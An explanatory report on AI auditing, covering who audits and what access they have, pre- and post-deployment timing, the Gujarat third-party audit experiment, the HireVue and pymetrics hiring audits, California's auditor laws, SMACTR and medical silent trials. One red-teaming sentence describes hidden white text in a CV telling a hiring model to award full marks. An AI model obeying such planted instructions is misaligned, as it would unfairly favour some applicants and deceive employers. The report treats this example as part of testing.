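# AI audits before and after deployment: who conducts them, when, and whether they change outcomes

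## What an AI audit is and how it is meant to reduce harm

An AI audit assesses an AI system, or the organisation that uses it, against stated expectations, and is meant to hold someone accountable for the result. The practice borrows from financial auditing and from an older kind of discrimination study. *Can AI be Accountable?* (Kun, 2025) describes how, in these studies, two testers who differ in one respect, such as ethnicity, approach the same landlord, and researchers record how the landlord treats each of them. Since about 2014, researchers have applied the same idea to software. New York City now requires audits of some hiring tools, and the European Union requires them of the largest online platforms.

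*AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed and colleagues, 2024) defines an audit as an independent assessment of an identified target against articulated expectations, for the purpose of accountability. Other researchers have since adopted this definition. Independence means that the assessors did not build the system, though they may work for the same company. The target must be a particular system, dataset or product, so studies of toy models that researchers trained for themselves do not count. The expectations can be as loose as a list of ethical principles or as exact as a numerical threshold. The assessment must also serve accountability, which excludes papers that measure fairness in the abstract without identifying anyone who would have to respond.

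In everyday use, the word "audit" is applied more loosely, and *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, notes that much of the work called auditing lacks independent oversight. Some researchers use the word more narrowly. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) reserves "audit" for technical tests and prefers "assurance" for tests combined with a review of procedures, partly because "audit" sounds punitive. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) counts only assessments in which the auditor has formal access to the system. That rule would exclude one of the most cited audits, the 2016 analysis by the news organisation ProPublica of a score that predicts reoffending, which found that the score wrongly flagged Black defendants more often than white ones. Requiring formal access makes sense when an auditor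 certifies compliance, because certification needs evidence from inside the system. The wider definition is better for studying whether audits change anything, because it includes audits by journalists and outside researchers.

### A hiring tool and the people around it

Suppose a software company builds a tool that reads job applications and scores each from 0 to 100. A supermarket chain buys it and invites everyone who scores above 70 to an interview. The software company is the developer because it builds the system, and the supermarket chain is the deployer because it uses the system on people. One organisation can be both the developer and the deployer.

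There are three kinds of auditor, which differ mainly in what they can see and what they are free to publish. An internal auditor works for the audited organisation but did not build the system. Amazon abandoned an experimental hiring algorithm after such a review by its staff showed that it discriminated against women. A contracted auditor is an outside firm or person hired by the audited organisation. For example, the screening company pymetrics hired two academics to examine its code. An independent third-party auditor, such as a regulator, a public audit office or a journalist, is one the audited organisation neither selects nor controls. *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), a survey of the field that describes both hiring cases, calls the three kinds first-, second- and third-party auditors. Birhane and colleagues use "internal auditor" more broadly, to include hired firms.

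### What an audit is not

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming one specific claim. The developer of the hiring tool evaluates it by scoring 5,000 old applications and counting how many high scorers did well in the job. Confirming that the tool never receives applicants' names would be verification. Audits use both. *Audit Cards* (2025), a proposal for reporting test results, uses "evaluation" for the test run during an audit. The 5,000 scores become audit evidence once someone outside the team that built the tool compares them with a stated standard and reports to someone who can act on the result.

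An impact assessment starts from the more open question of whom a tool might hurt and how. For the supermarket, the answer might be a ranked list that puts parents with career gaps near the top and applicants writing in a second language below them. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* distinguishes the two by their final output. An audit ends with a determination against criteria, such as pass or fail, while an impact assessment ends with a list of risks. The terms are not used consistently, though. *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises a scheme in which a "risk assessment" comes before launch and an "impact evaluation" studies effects on people afterwards, which makes the latter close to a post-deployment audit.

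In a red-team exercise, people or other AI models try to make the system misbehave. A red team testing the hiring tool might hide white text in a CV instructing the model to award full marks. *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons* (2024), published by an industry consortium, classes red-teaming as exploratory evaluation, as opposed to directed tests for known risks. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats it as one part of a wider testing programme. A successful red-team attack shows that a failure can happen but not how many applicants it has affected.

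Routine monitoring measures a system while it is in use. The supermarket's human resources staff might keep a dashboard of average scores by week and by store, and call the developer if the average drops suddenly. This differs from an audit because nobody has stated in advance what the scores should be, and the staff who watch them also run the system. Monitoring and auditing overlap when an auditor uses the dashboard's records as evidence, and more so when an auditor checks a system continuously instead of once a year.

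### Where audits fall in a system's life

NIST, the US standards agency, draws the life of an AI system as a circle that starts with planning and design and includes testing and evaluation at every stage. The table follows the hiring tool through seven stages. A pre-deployment audit finishes before the system makes or informs real decisions. A post-deployment audit examines a system already in use, by reviewing its real decisions or testing the live system.

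| Stage | What happens to the hiring tool | Which audit fits |
|---|---|---|
| Design | The developer decides what the score should predict, such as staying a year in the job | Pre-deployment, of plans and procedures |
| Training | The developer fits the model to records of past employees | Pre-deployment, of the data and its documentation |
| Testing | The developer scores old or invented applications | Pre-deployment, of the model |
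| Pilot | The supermarket tries the tool in ten stores | Pre-deployment if no recruiter sees the scores; post-deployment if recruiters use them |
| Deployment | Recruiters in every store use the scores | Post-deployment, of real decisions |
| Update | The developer retrains the model, or the supermarket moves the cut-off from 70 to 80 | Pre-deployment for the new version, post-deployment for the old one |
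| Retirement | The supermarket stops using the tool | Post-deployment, from stored records |

Audits are easiest to misclassify as pre- or post-deployment when they take place around a pilot. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), written for NIST, defines the post-deployment period as starting when a system enters "at least partial working operation". A pilot in ten stores meets that definition. If recruiters in those stores reject people because of a score, the rejections are real, and an audit that begins afterwards is too late to protect those applicants.

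Neither kind of audit replaces the other. Tests before release mostly take place in controlled settings, and Rao and colleagues point to evidence that even rigorously tested systems do not always perform in real use as they did in the test. An audit of real decisions can only happen after people have gone through the system. The findings of both kinds can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that, for the most capable general-purpose models, an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as the model, the surrounding software or users' behaviour changes. A hiring tool may change more slowly, but a new cut-off score can immediately alter who gets an interview.

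### What an audit can examine

*Auditing large language models* (2023) divides audits into three layers: the organisation that provides the technology, the model itself, and the applications that people build on it. With a small adjustment, the scheme fits any AI system, and an auditor can examine the organisation's procedures, the model, or the outcomes for people.

An audit of procedures examines how the organisation makes and supervises the system. The auditor reviews the management structure, collects records of design choices and training data, and identifies who is responsible for what. At the supermarket, the auditor would ask who chose the cut-off of 70, whether a recruiter may overrule a score, and where a rejected applicant's complaint goes.

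To audit the model, the auditor feeds the tool inputs and studies the outputs. The auditor might submit 500 pairs of invented applications, identical except that one of each pair mentions a year of parental leave, and compare the scores. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) calls something close to this the narrow conception of AI auditing. It suits the search for unlawful discrimination because the auditor can set it up as an experiment.

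Outcomes are which applicants got interviews and jobs, and whether recruiters treated the score as advice or as an order. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) stresses that failures can arise outside the model, where the parts of a system meet or where users trust a recommendation too much. It adds that no good benchmarks exist for auditing how people and AI systems work together. Some researchers study the wider setting through interviews and workshops with affected people, but these "ecosystem" audits account for only 15 of the 337 academic abstracts that Birhane and colleagues collected from 2018 to 2022.

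A good result on one object is weak evidence about the others. The supermarket may have exemplary paperwork and a biased model. Or the model may treat the invented pairs identically while recruiters at one store use the score only to confirm rejections they had already decided. Brundage and colleagues call judging the whole from one part an "abstraction error". Someone who commissions an audit can guard against this error by writing down, before the work starts, which object the auditor will examine and which conclusions the result will not support.

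### From a fault to less harm

An audit does not protect anyone by itself. For it to reduce harm, five things have to be true in turn:

1. A fault exists. The hiring tool marks down applicants with career gaps, most of whom are women returning from parental leave.
2. The auditor finds the fault.
3. Someone with the power to act learns of it.
4. The system, or the way people use it, changes.
5. Fewer people suffer the harm.

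An audit can fail to reduce harm at any step. If the tool has no fault to begin with, an audit may reassure people, but there is no harm to reduce. An auditor whose brief covers only sex and race will miss a tool's bias against older applicants.

An auditor's ability to find a fault depends on its access and computing resources. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,650 small classifiers whose average predictions for two groups differed by varying amounts. They then had a simulated auditor, itself a small neural network, estimate each gap, and varied its size, the number of queries it could make and its access to the model's internals. Queries and computing capacity mattered more than access to the internals. But that access was decisive in a separate task, where a dishonest developer reported the model's answer to a different input.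 Both experiments tested detection under laboratory conditions, and neither involved anyone who could act on the findings.

The auditor's client may be the only one who learns of a fault. *Who Audits the Auditors?* recounts that the screening company HireVue put the report of its contracted audit behind a non-disclosure agreement, and that critics accused the company of misrepresenting the results. It also matters who receives the findings, because the supermarket's head of recruitment can change a tool that disadvantages women, while an applicant who reads about the problem cannot.

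People who know an audit's results and have the power to act on them may still do nothing. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Code & conduct* (2024) calls audits "necessary, but not sufficient" for accountability, because developers may not respond to the results by reducing harm, withdrawing products or compensating anyone. *Compliant But Unsatisfactory* (Jin, Asemota and colleagues, 2026) examined five reports in which US forensic laboratories validated software that weighs whether a suspect's DNA is present in a crime-scene sample. Under the governing standard, laboratories are expected to restrict the software's use where testing shows failures. None of the five reports set such restrictions, yet all could pass as compliant. Courts have acted on such limits where they exist, excluding the software's results in two federal cases because the samples fell outside the range established by the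 laboratory's own validation.

An audit may change a product without leaving people better off. Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) showed that commercial software misjudged the gender of darker-skinned women more often than that of lighter-skinned men, and the companies then quickly improved its accuracy. That is good evidence that an audit can change a product. But whether fewer people were harmed depends on what customers used the software for, which accuracy figures don't measure. Similarly, whether women who applied to Amazon benefited when it abandoned its algorithm depends on how fairly its recruiters chose without it.

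Kun describes accountability in similar terms, as a series of states running from a request for information, through discussion, judgement and sanction, to an update of the AI system, with only some probability of passing from each state to the next. The series stops at the update, one step short of the people affected. The arithmetic is discouraging all the same. If *p*₁ to *p*₅ are the chances that each of the five links holds, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance that the audit reduces harm by this route is

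*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅.

If every link is at 80 per cent, the product is about 33 per cent. Raising detection to 100 per cent increases the product to only 41 per cent. If nobody ever acts on the findings, the product is zero, regardless of the auditor's skill.

For the same reason, evidence that an early link holds does not show that the last one does. A study may show that auditors detect bias reliably, or that newspapers covered their findings, without showing what happened to applicants. The word "impact" can obscure this difference, because it can include media coverage of a fault that nobody fixed. Birhane and colleagues counted impact as broadly as they could, including media coverage of an overlooked harm, and still concluded that only some audits lead to accountability.

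The product leaves out two effects. The favourable one is that a developer who expects an audit may repair the tool beforehand, so the audit does some good even if the auditor finds nothing. Kun's diagram allows for this with arrows that run directly from the request for information to the update. Brundage and colleagues also expect that the prospect of outside review may encourage developers to invest in safeguards earlier.

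The other effect is false reassurance, or "audit washing", in which a weak audit makes a bad system look credible and so prolongs its use. Jin and colleagues see this danger with the DNA software, because judges consider compliance with standards when they decide whether a jury may see its results. In *United States v. Anderson*, the court treated such compliance as a reason to admit the results.

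## Choosing who audits and what they may see

A company that wants an audit mainly for reassurance can hire someone who is unlikely to find much, or give a good auditor too little to examine. Anyone who commissions or relies on an audit needs to know who picked the auditor, who paid, what the auditor saw, and who controlled the report.

### Four kinds of auditor

The table splits independent third-party auditors into two columns. Regulators and public audit offices (state bodies that examine government agencies' spending and performance) can often demand records, which researchers and journalists who test a system uninvited cannot do.

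| | Internal auditor | Contracted auditor | Regulator or public audit office | Uninvited researcher or journalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Potentially everything | Whatever the contract grants | Whatever the law grants | Public versions of the system, released or leaked records |
| Expertise | Knows the product well | Varies widely between firms | Strong on law, often short of technical staff | Often deep in one method or subject |
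| Independence | Weak, because the employer controls pay and promotion | Weak if the client selects and pays | Strong towards companies, less so towards government | Strong, though funders may matter |
| Power to publish | Little | Only what the contract allows | Usually wide, within confidentiality rules | Wide, with legal risk |
| Power to compel change | None, but close to those who can act | None beyond withholding approval | Regulators can order or penalise; audit offices mostly recommend | None beyond publicity and evidence for lawsuits |

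Internal auditors work closest to the people who can repair a system, and *Who Audits the Auditors?* describes them as well placed to get problems fixed. But it notes that companies seldom publish the results or disclose whether anyone followed the recommendations. The public learned of Amazon's abandoned hiring algorithm only years later, through a Reuters reporter, according to *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, an analysis from the Brookings think tank. An employer can also silence its auditors. *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) cites reports that Google dismissed members of its internal AI team and blocked their criticism of large language models, and that Facebook suppressed researchers' warnings about bias and misinformation. Internal auditors may also overlook outsiders' concerns. For example, a company that sells policing software will ask police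 officers what they need from it but may never consult the residents of the areas they patrol.

A contracted auditor brings an outside view, but only if the company will accept one. In The Markup's news article *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* (2021), the auditor Cathy O'Neil said lawyers were the most common reason she lost work. They feared that the company would lose "plausible deniability" if it learned of a problem it could not fix. Non-disclosure agreements covered almost all audit reports at the time. Rumman Chowdhury, who founded another auditing firm, said she had declined audits when companies demanded to review them before release.

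Regulators can miss obvious faults even when they have legal powers that contractors lack. NIST regularly tests face recognition products, but it did not measure differences between demographic groups until *Gender Shades* had shown that they existed. NIST's earlier results had concealed error rates up to 100 times higher for Asian and African American people than for white men. Raji and colleagues also fault the US Food and Drug Administration for relying largely on companies' own benchmarks when it assesses medical AI. Staffing is part of the problem. The Algorithmic Accountability Act, a 2022 bill in Congress, called for 75 new posts at the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection regulator.

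Uninvited auditors have the best record of publicly exposing harm. Deborah Raji and colleagues credit them with prompting lawsuits, congressional hearings and the withdrawal or redesign of systems. But they depend on other people to act on their findings. Raji told The Markup that people readily understand photographs and error rates in face recognition, while bias in an algorithm that sets interest rates is harder to turn into a public issue. Because they work without a company's permission, uninvited auditors also risk breaking computer access laws.

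The supermarket in the running example could sensibly use an internal auditor to catch faults early, but that auditor is unlikely to convince rejected applicants that the tool is fair. A contracted auditor could convince them only if the contract allows the auditor to report unfavorable findings.

### When the audited party picks and pays

Suppose the company that built the hiring tool needs an audit every year and can choose among ten firms. A firm that reports serious bias may lose next year's contract to a more lenient rival. Over time, the lenient firms keep their clients and the strict ones shrink, even if nobody offers a bribe. Brookings makes this argument about AI auditors, which survive only if they can sell their services.

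Concern for their reputation can make auditors more careful. Ernst & Young suffered for missing an alleged $2 billion fraud at its client Wirecard, and other accountants took note. Brookings sees no equivalent for algorithms, because the harm falls on scattered individuals who may never learn of it, and because discriminatory software does not bankrupt a company.

The strongest evidence on how much this conflict matters comes from pollution control. In Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, plants with a high potential to pollute must submit a yearly audit to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. The rules included safeguards: team members needed relevant degrees, the regulator recertified teams every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500) for an audit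 that cost about 40,000 to do properly, which suggests that many auditors skipped some tests.

*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of a different system, run with the regulator. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the other 240 in the old one.

| | Old system | New system |
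|---|---|---|
| Selection | The plant chose its auditor | The researchers assigned auditors at random |
| Pay | The plant negotiated a price and paid it | A central pool paid 45,000 rupees per audit; in the second year the fee ranged from 35,000 to 52,500, depending on accuracy |
| Back-checks | Nobody verified the auditor's readings | Independent engineers repeated a random 20 per cent of visits, and auditors did not know which |

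Under the old system, the auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants broke the limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in chimney smoke. The back-checks found that 59 per cent did, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the experimenters' research network. The auditors reported 73 per cent of readings as just under the limit, when only 19 per cent actually were.

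The new system made false reports of compliance about 80 per cent less common across all pollutants. Auditors still reported 39 per cent of particulate readings as just under the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks. Auditors who worked under both systems in the same period reported more accurately under the new one, so the improvement came from their incentives and not from better auditors.

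A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that plants in the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings. The reductions came from the dirtiest plants, which fits the regulator's habit of reserving its harshest penalties, such as closure, for extreme readings. The experiment is unusual among studies of auditing because it follows the effect of a reform from the auditor's pay through to the harm that audits are meant to prevent.

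In a parallel trial, Duflo and colleagues tested whether more government inspections would work as well. They doubled inspections at randomly chosen plants, from about two to four a year. Inspectors cited more violations, but in the preliminary analysis pollution fell by only about 0.1 standard deviations, which the researchers could not distinguish from no change. They suggest that several steps still separated an inspection from the threat of a penalty. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports that the regulator adopted random assignment of auditors in 2015.

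### How far Gujarat carries over to AI

J-PAL thinks it reasonable to expect similar results in other audit markets, since nearly all of them let the audited firm choose and pay its auditor. The incentive is the same in AI. The back-check would also work well for simple numerical results. If an auditor reports that the hiring tool advances women at 90 per cent of the rate for men, a second auditor with the same records can recalculate the figure in an afternoon.

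Other parts transfer less easily. An auditor can measure the dust from a chimney and compare it with a legal limit, but AI auditors often have neither a settled measurement nor a limit. *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), from the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know. Two honest auditors could therefore disagree about whether a chatbot gives safe medical advice, and a back-check would not reveal which of them was careless.

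Random assignment needs a large pool of interchangeable auditors. Chowdhury counted only 10 to 20 reputable firms in 2021, and although the market has grown since, a specialist in credit models cannot simply replace a specialist in chatbots. The Gujarat regulator also had real power, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to almost 10 per cent of plants for some period. A more truthful audit report may change nothing if no regulator reads it.

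The plants in the new system received all the changes at once, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. A government that copies only one of them, such as a fixed fee, may not get the same result. The safest lesson for AI is that qualifications and rotation rules did not keep auditors honest while their clients chose and paid them.

### Two paid audits of hiring software

The Gujarat auditors misreported what they measured. In an AI audit, the client can also influence what the auditor measures and what the public learns about the audit. Two voluntary, vendor-funded audits of hiring software show how much the terms of an audit matter.

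HireVue sells software that scores job candidates from recorded video interviews and games. In 2020 it hired O'Neil's firm, ORCAA, which examined only one use of the software, ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scored each candidate on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranked the candidates. The top group went on to an interview, the bottom group was rejected, and a person reviewed the rest. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) warns that this use was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. The audit did not cover the custom assessments that predict how well a candidate would do in a particular job.

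ORCAA interviewed HireVue staff, a client and groups representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, and then agreed a list of fixes with the company. The interviews prompted an analysis which found that the software set aside some ethnic groups' answers for human review more often than others', mostly because the answers were very short. HireVue closed that gap by scoring short answers automatically. But ORCAA accepted HireVue's word on the progress of all the fixes, and an equal rate of human review does not mean that these candidates got more interviews.

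The dispute began when HireVue announced the result in a press release, *Industry leadership*. The company said that ORCAA had audited "a representative pre-built assessment", which is hard to reconcile with ORCAA's own caveat, and quoted the finding that the assessments "work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". Critics accused HireVue of turning a narrow review into a general endorsement. HireVue answered that the press release had named the specific use, that ORCAA had asked to study a single case and that the auditors had unlimited access. Despite the reports of a non-disclosure agreement, it told The Markup that it had made the report public.

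Full access does not help if the audit plan does not use it. ORCAA's audit of HireVue was shallow, even by HireVue's account. Brookings notes that ORCAA examined documents but did not analyse the company's data or test its models. HireVue's chief data scientist said that ORCAA had concentrated on how the algorithm affected stakeholders.

The other vendor, pymetrics, uses games to compare applicants with a client's best current employees. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, by Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, describes how a team from Northeastern University checked one of the company's claims, that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule. Under this US rule of thumb, each group's pass rate should be at least 80 per cent of the highest group's rate. The auditors read the source code, analysed data and looked for ways a pymetrics employee might accidentally or deliberately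 bypass the four-fifths test. They concluded that the company did what it claimed and had adequate safeguards.

The terms were much better than in the HireVue audit. The auditors kept their test plan secret from pymetrics and received the money as a grant before they delivered results. They had the right to publish, although the code and data stayed confidential. According to Brookings, they examined seven models, some of them picked at random from recent clients. On a web page called *Algorithm Audits*, the auditors posted their contract and a lightly redacted copy of the report. They also disclosed there that the lead auditor, Christo Wilson, had promised not to work for a competitor.

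These terms made it hard for pymetrics to influence the findings, but the audit's question stayed close to the company's own marketing. The audit covered only tests that pymetrics ran before releasing a model. It did not examine whether real applicants from different groups then passed at similar rates, and the auditors did not publish bias figures for the finished models. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for pymetrics, though Wilson and colleagues state that the company's staff did not alter the audit's methods or results. Researchers in the field still objected in an open letter when pymetrics advertised the work as a "third-party audit". By the definitions used here, it was a fairly good contracted audit.

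### What each level of access can show

HireVue's auditors mainly had access to documents and people, while the pymetrics auditors had access to code and data, which affected what each group could conclude. Auditors can have four main levels of access, each suited to different questions.

An auditor with only query access can submit inputs and see outputs, as any customer could. This is enough to test whether the supermarket's tool gives a lower score to an application that mentions parental leave. Buolamwini and Gebru compared commercial face analysis products using only queries. But an auditor cannot learn from queries how many real applicants lost an interview, or whether recruiters follow the score. Outsiders may not have even this access, since a company that sells only to employers has no public version to test.

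Outcome data records what happened to real people, so an auditor who has the scores, the interview invitations and each applicant's sex can calculate whether women got fewer interviews. The same records may not show whether the cause was the model, the cut-off score, a recruiter's habits or differences in who applied. Data on group membership is also often missing. ORCAA notes that employers often do not collect information on disability or religion, and pymetrics, which did ask about gender and ethnicity, got answers from just over 75 per cent of players.

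Access to documents and staff helps auditors answer questions about purpose and responsibility, such as why the supermarket set its cut-off at 70. Interviews can also uncover problems nobody had thought to measure. For example, people ORCAA consulted asked whether some groups were more likely to abandon the assessment. An auditor who studied only completed assessments would miss this. But staff may be wrong about their own system or describe it too favourably.

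An auditor can check such descriptions against the code and weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which determine its outputs). The Northeastern team could confirm from the source code that the fairness test ran as pymetrics said. This was manageable because the models used only 64 input features and a method that people can interpret. Nobody can read the billions of weights in a large language model this way, so access to them mainly lets auditors run more kinds of test. Goyal and colleagues showed in their simulations that such access also makes cheating harder.

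The access an auditor needs depends on the question, and more access is not always more useful. If the supermarket wants to know whether its recruiters treat women fairly, interview records from the stores will help more than the source code. A contract should therefore state the question first, then the access needed to answer it. Brookings recommends that auditors have unrestricted access to some combination of data, code and trained models, and that they check what the company hands over for signs of manipulation. The audit report should list any access that the company refused.

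### Who may audit under the new rules

For most of the field's history, anyone could call themselves an AI auditor, but that is starting to change. On 9 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditors (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026).

AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), which carries the text of the law, defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that an organisation needs to comply with state law. Applicants pay a fee and describe their methods and qualifications, but do not have to pass an examination. Auditors must use competent staff and follow recognised standards. The state can deregister an auditor who breaks the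 rules, usually after a complaint.

The law's independence rules bar auditors from evaluating their own work or holding a financial interest likely to impair their judgement. A firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had a major role at the audited company in the matter under review. An earlier draft would also have stopped auditors from taking a job with the audited company for a year after the audit, but the final version bans job-seeking only while the audit is under way. The auditor must give the audited company a report that states its limitations, including gaps in access, but the law does not require anyone to publish it.

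SB 813 adds a more selective title, "independent verification organisation", for auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks. A state agency must set the criteria for designating them by 1 January 2028. According to the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), they may accept market-rate fees from the company they assess, provided that the fee does not depend on the result. SB 813 does not require companies to hire one, whereas Illinois will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

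Legislators also weakened the legal protection a company could get from a favourable audit, which gives companies less reason to shop around for an easy auditor. An early draft of SB 813 gave certified developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and a later draft let courts presume that those developers had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit that follows an approved standard is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but does not settle it.

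Compared with the arrangement in Gujarat, both laws leave the main conflict of interest in place. The audited company still chooses and pays the auditor, and neither law provides for random back-checks. Banning fees that depend on results prevents the most blatant abuse, but an auditor who wants to be rehired still has a reason to be lenient. New York City's hiring law also requires an independent auditor and lets employers pay for the audit.

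ISO/IEC 42006, an international standard from 2025, sets requirements for the bodies that certify an organisation's AI management system against a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate covers procedures and does not establish that any particular tool is fair.

### Accreditation and critical outsiders

Accreditation means that a recognised body checks an auditor's competence and independence before the auditor may practise or use a title. California's register falls short of this, while designation under SB 813 comes closer. *Who Audits the Auditors?*, which draws on ten interviews and a survey of 152 people in and around the field, recommends formal evaluation of auditors and possibly accreditation. The argument for this is that buyers cannot easily tell a careful audit from a superficial one, so careless firms can undercut careful ones. Chowdhury complained in 2021 that plenty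 of people would "make a nice looking website and call it a day". Common standards would also help. Brookings suggests that under clear standards the HireVue review might have counted as a case study instead of an audit.

The objection to accreditation is that it may shut out the people who find the most embarrassing faults. ProPublica's journalists and the *Gender Shades* researchers worked without a licence, and public bodies had missed what the researchers found. Raji and colleagues say that laws providing for outside scrutiny already limit who can carry it out. The European Union's Digital Services Act, for example, reserves special access to platforms for academic researchers, which excludes most journalists and campaign groups. Industry may also shape the rules on who can audit. SB 813 requires working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts,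 and AB 1405 treats licensed accountants who follow their own profession's standards as meeting its independence rules.

Accreditation can keep incompetent auditors out of a market, but it does not stop good ones from leaving if clients prefer cheap and favourable reports. Gujarat's auditors were certified, and most had the skills to do the job. Yet many of those with the best reputations told the researchers that they had cut back or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

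The two positions are easier to reconcile if accreditation applies only to auditors who certify that a company complies with a law or standard. Others have to rely on that certification, so it makes sense to check who issues it. Anyone could still test a system and publish the results without accreditation. AB 1405 appears to draw roughly this line, because it covers auditors who assess compliance controls on someone else's behalf and seems to exclude a newspaper that tests a hiring tool for its own story. The newspaper still has no right to the company's data and no protection if the company sues. Raji and colleagues list access and legal immunity among the privileges that a well-designed audit system can give auditors, and uninvited auditors need both more than they need accreditation.

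## Auditing a system before it is used

Uninvited auditors rarely get to examine a system before its release, so internal and contracted auditors do most pre-deployment audits. If they find a serious fault, the organisation can still repair or drop the system before it affects anyone. Whether it does depends largely on what the organisation and the auditor agreed before testing began.

### The steps in order

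For the supermarket's hiring tool, a full pre-deployment audit has eight steps.

1. Fix the intended use and the people affected. The auditor writes down that the tool will score applications for shop-floor jobs, that recruiters will interview everyone above 70, and that applicants include parents returning to work and people writing in a second language. Using the scores for promotions would need another audit.
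2. List the possible harms. A 2025 slide deck for a California Assembly committee, also called *Algorithm Audits*, recommends a grid with groups of people on one side and their concerns on the other. The auditor marks the most serious combinations and designs a test for each.
3. Choose measures and pass marks before anyone sees a result. One pass mark might be an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Another might limit how many qualified applicants the tool may wrongly reject in any group.
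4. Check the data and the target. The auditor asks who is missing from the records and whether the tool predicts the right thing. Staying a year in the job may say as much about the store manager as about the employee.
5. Test the tool on held-out data, meaning records that the developer did not use for training, and report the results for each group separately.
6. Test the whole workflow. Recruiters use the tool on old applications, some with deliberately wrong scores, and the auditor counts how many errors they correct.
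7. Run a silent trial or a limited pilot. In a silent trial, the tool scores live applications but no recruiter sees the scores. In a limited pilot, recruiters in a few stores use them under close supervision.
8. Record a decision to release the tool, change it or stop.

### Where the procedure came from

Much of this sequence goes back to SMACTR (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), a framework for internal audits that Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) set out in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*. Most of them worked at Google, and they borrowed from aerospace, medical devices and finance. They illustrated the stages with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a smile detector to trigger the camera in photo booths, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

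During scoping, the auditors read the product team's requirements, look for similar products elsewhere, and write an ethical review and a social impact assessment. They barely work with the system itself at this stage.

In the mapping stage, auditors establish who built what, interview the engineers and begin a "failure modes and effects analysis", a safety engineering method that lists the ways a product could fail and the consequences of each. For example, if a tool that flags possible child abuse raises too many alarms, it overwhelms staff and may separate families that could have recovered, while too few alarms may leave a child injured or dead. A smile detector has lower stakes, but it may not work for autistic people or for people whose culture treats smiling more formally.

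During artifact collection, the auditors use a checklist to confirm that the necessary documents exist. These include a datasheet, which describes the training data, and a model card, which describes the model's purpose and its performance for different groups. If any documents are missing, the auditors can write them or require the product team to do so. The smile detector's datasheet shows that more than three-quarters of the people in its training photographs are 45 or younger.

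The auditors then test the system by trying to cause the failures on their list, starting with the highest risks, and rate each risk by likelihood and severity. In the reflection stage, they compare the results with the organisation's principles and agree on fixes with the engineers. They also compile a history file so that someone could later reconstruct the key decisions. The consultancy can approve the smile detector once it has retrained the model on more varied faces and added a screen asking for permission. It may have to delay or cancel the child-abuse tool.

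SMACTR does not define how well a system must perform to pass. Raji and colleagues expect engineers who learn that their model works less well for one group to ask how small the gap must be. Safety engineers usually define a level below which they tolerate a risk, but Raji and colleagues suggest only that something similar could be developed for ethics. Both clients in the paper are fictional, so it cannot show that the method prevents harm.

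### What later work added

The most useful addition is the silent trial, which comes mainly from medicine. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict which kidneys had an obstruction that would need surgery. The model's AUC was 0.90 on a held-out fifth of the original data. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

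The researchers then ran the model on new patients from August to December 2020 without showing clinicians the predictions. The AUC fell to 0.50, and the model classified every kidney as obstructed. The new patients were younger and more often had an obstruction on the right side, but adjusting for age and side barely helped. The main problem was that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNG files. Converting the new images raised the AUC to about 0.85, and a retrained version reached about 0.91 on a second group of new patients. The problem had not shown up in the held-out test because the test images came from the same collection as the training images.

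Kwong and colleagues also set a target of catching 90 per cent of obstructed kidneys, because they considered missing one particularly harmful. The final model met the target for both sexes and for every make of ultrasound machine in the second trial. But the result for girls was based on only six obstructed kidneys, and the model correctly cleared just over half of the unobstructed ones.

*A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies from 2015 to 2025 and no formal guidelines for conducting them. Most of the studies reported technical measures such as AUC, but far fewer checked the model's outputs against what clinicians found, and relatively few discussed how staff would use the tool. Members of the review team want silent trials to become mandatory in medicine, according to the University of Adelaide's *Calls for global guidelines for safer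 AI use in medicine*.

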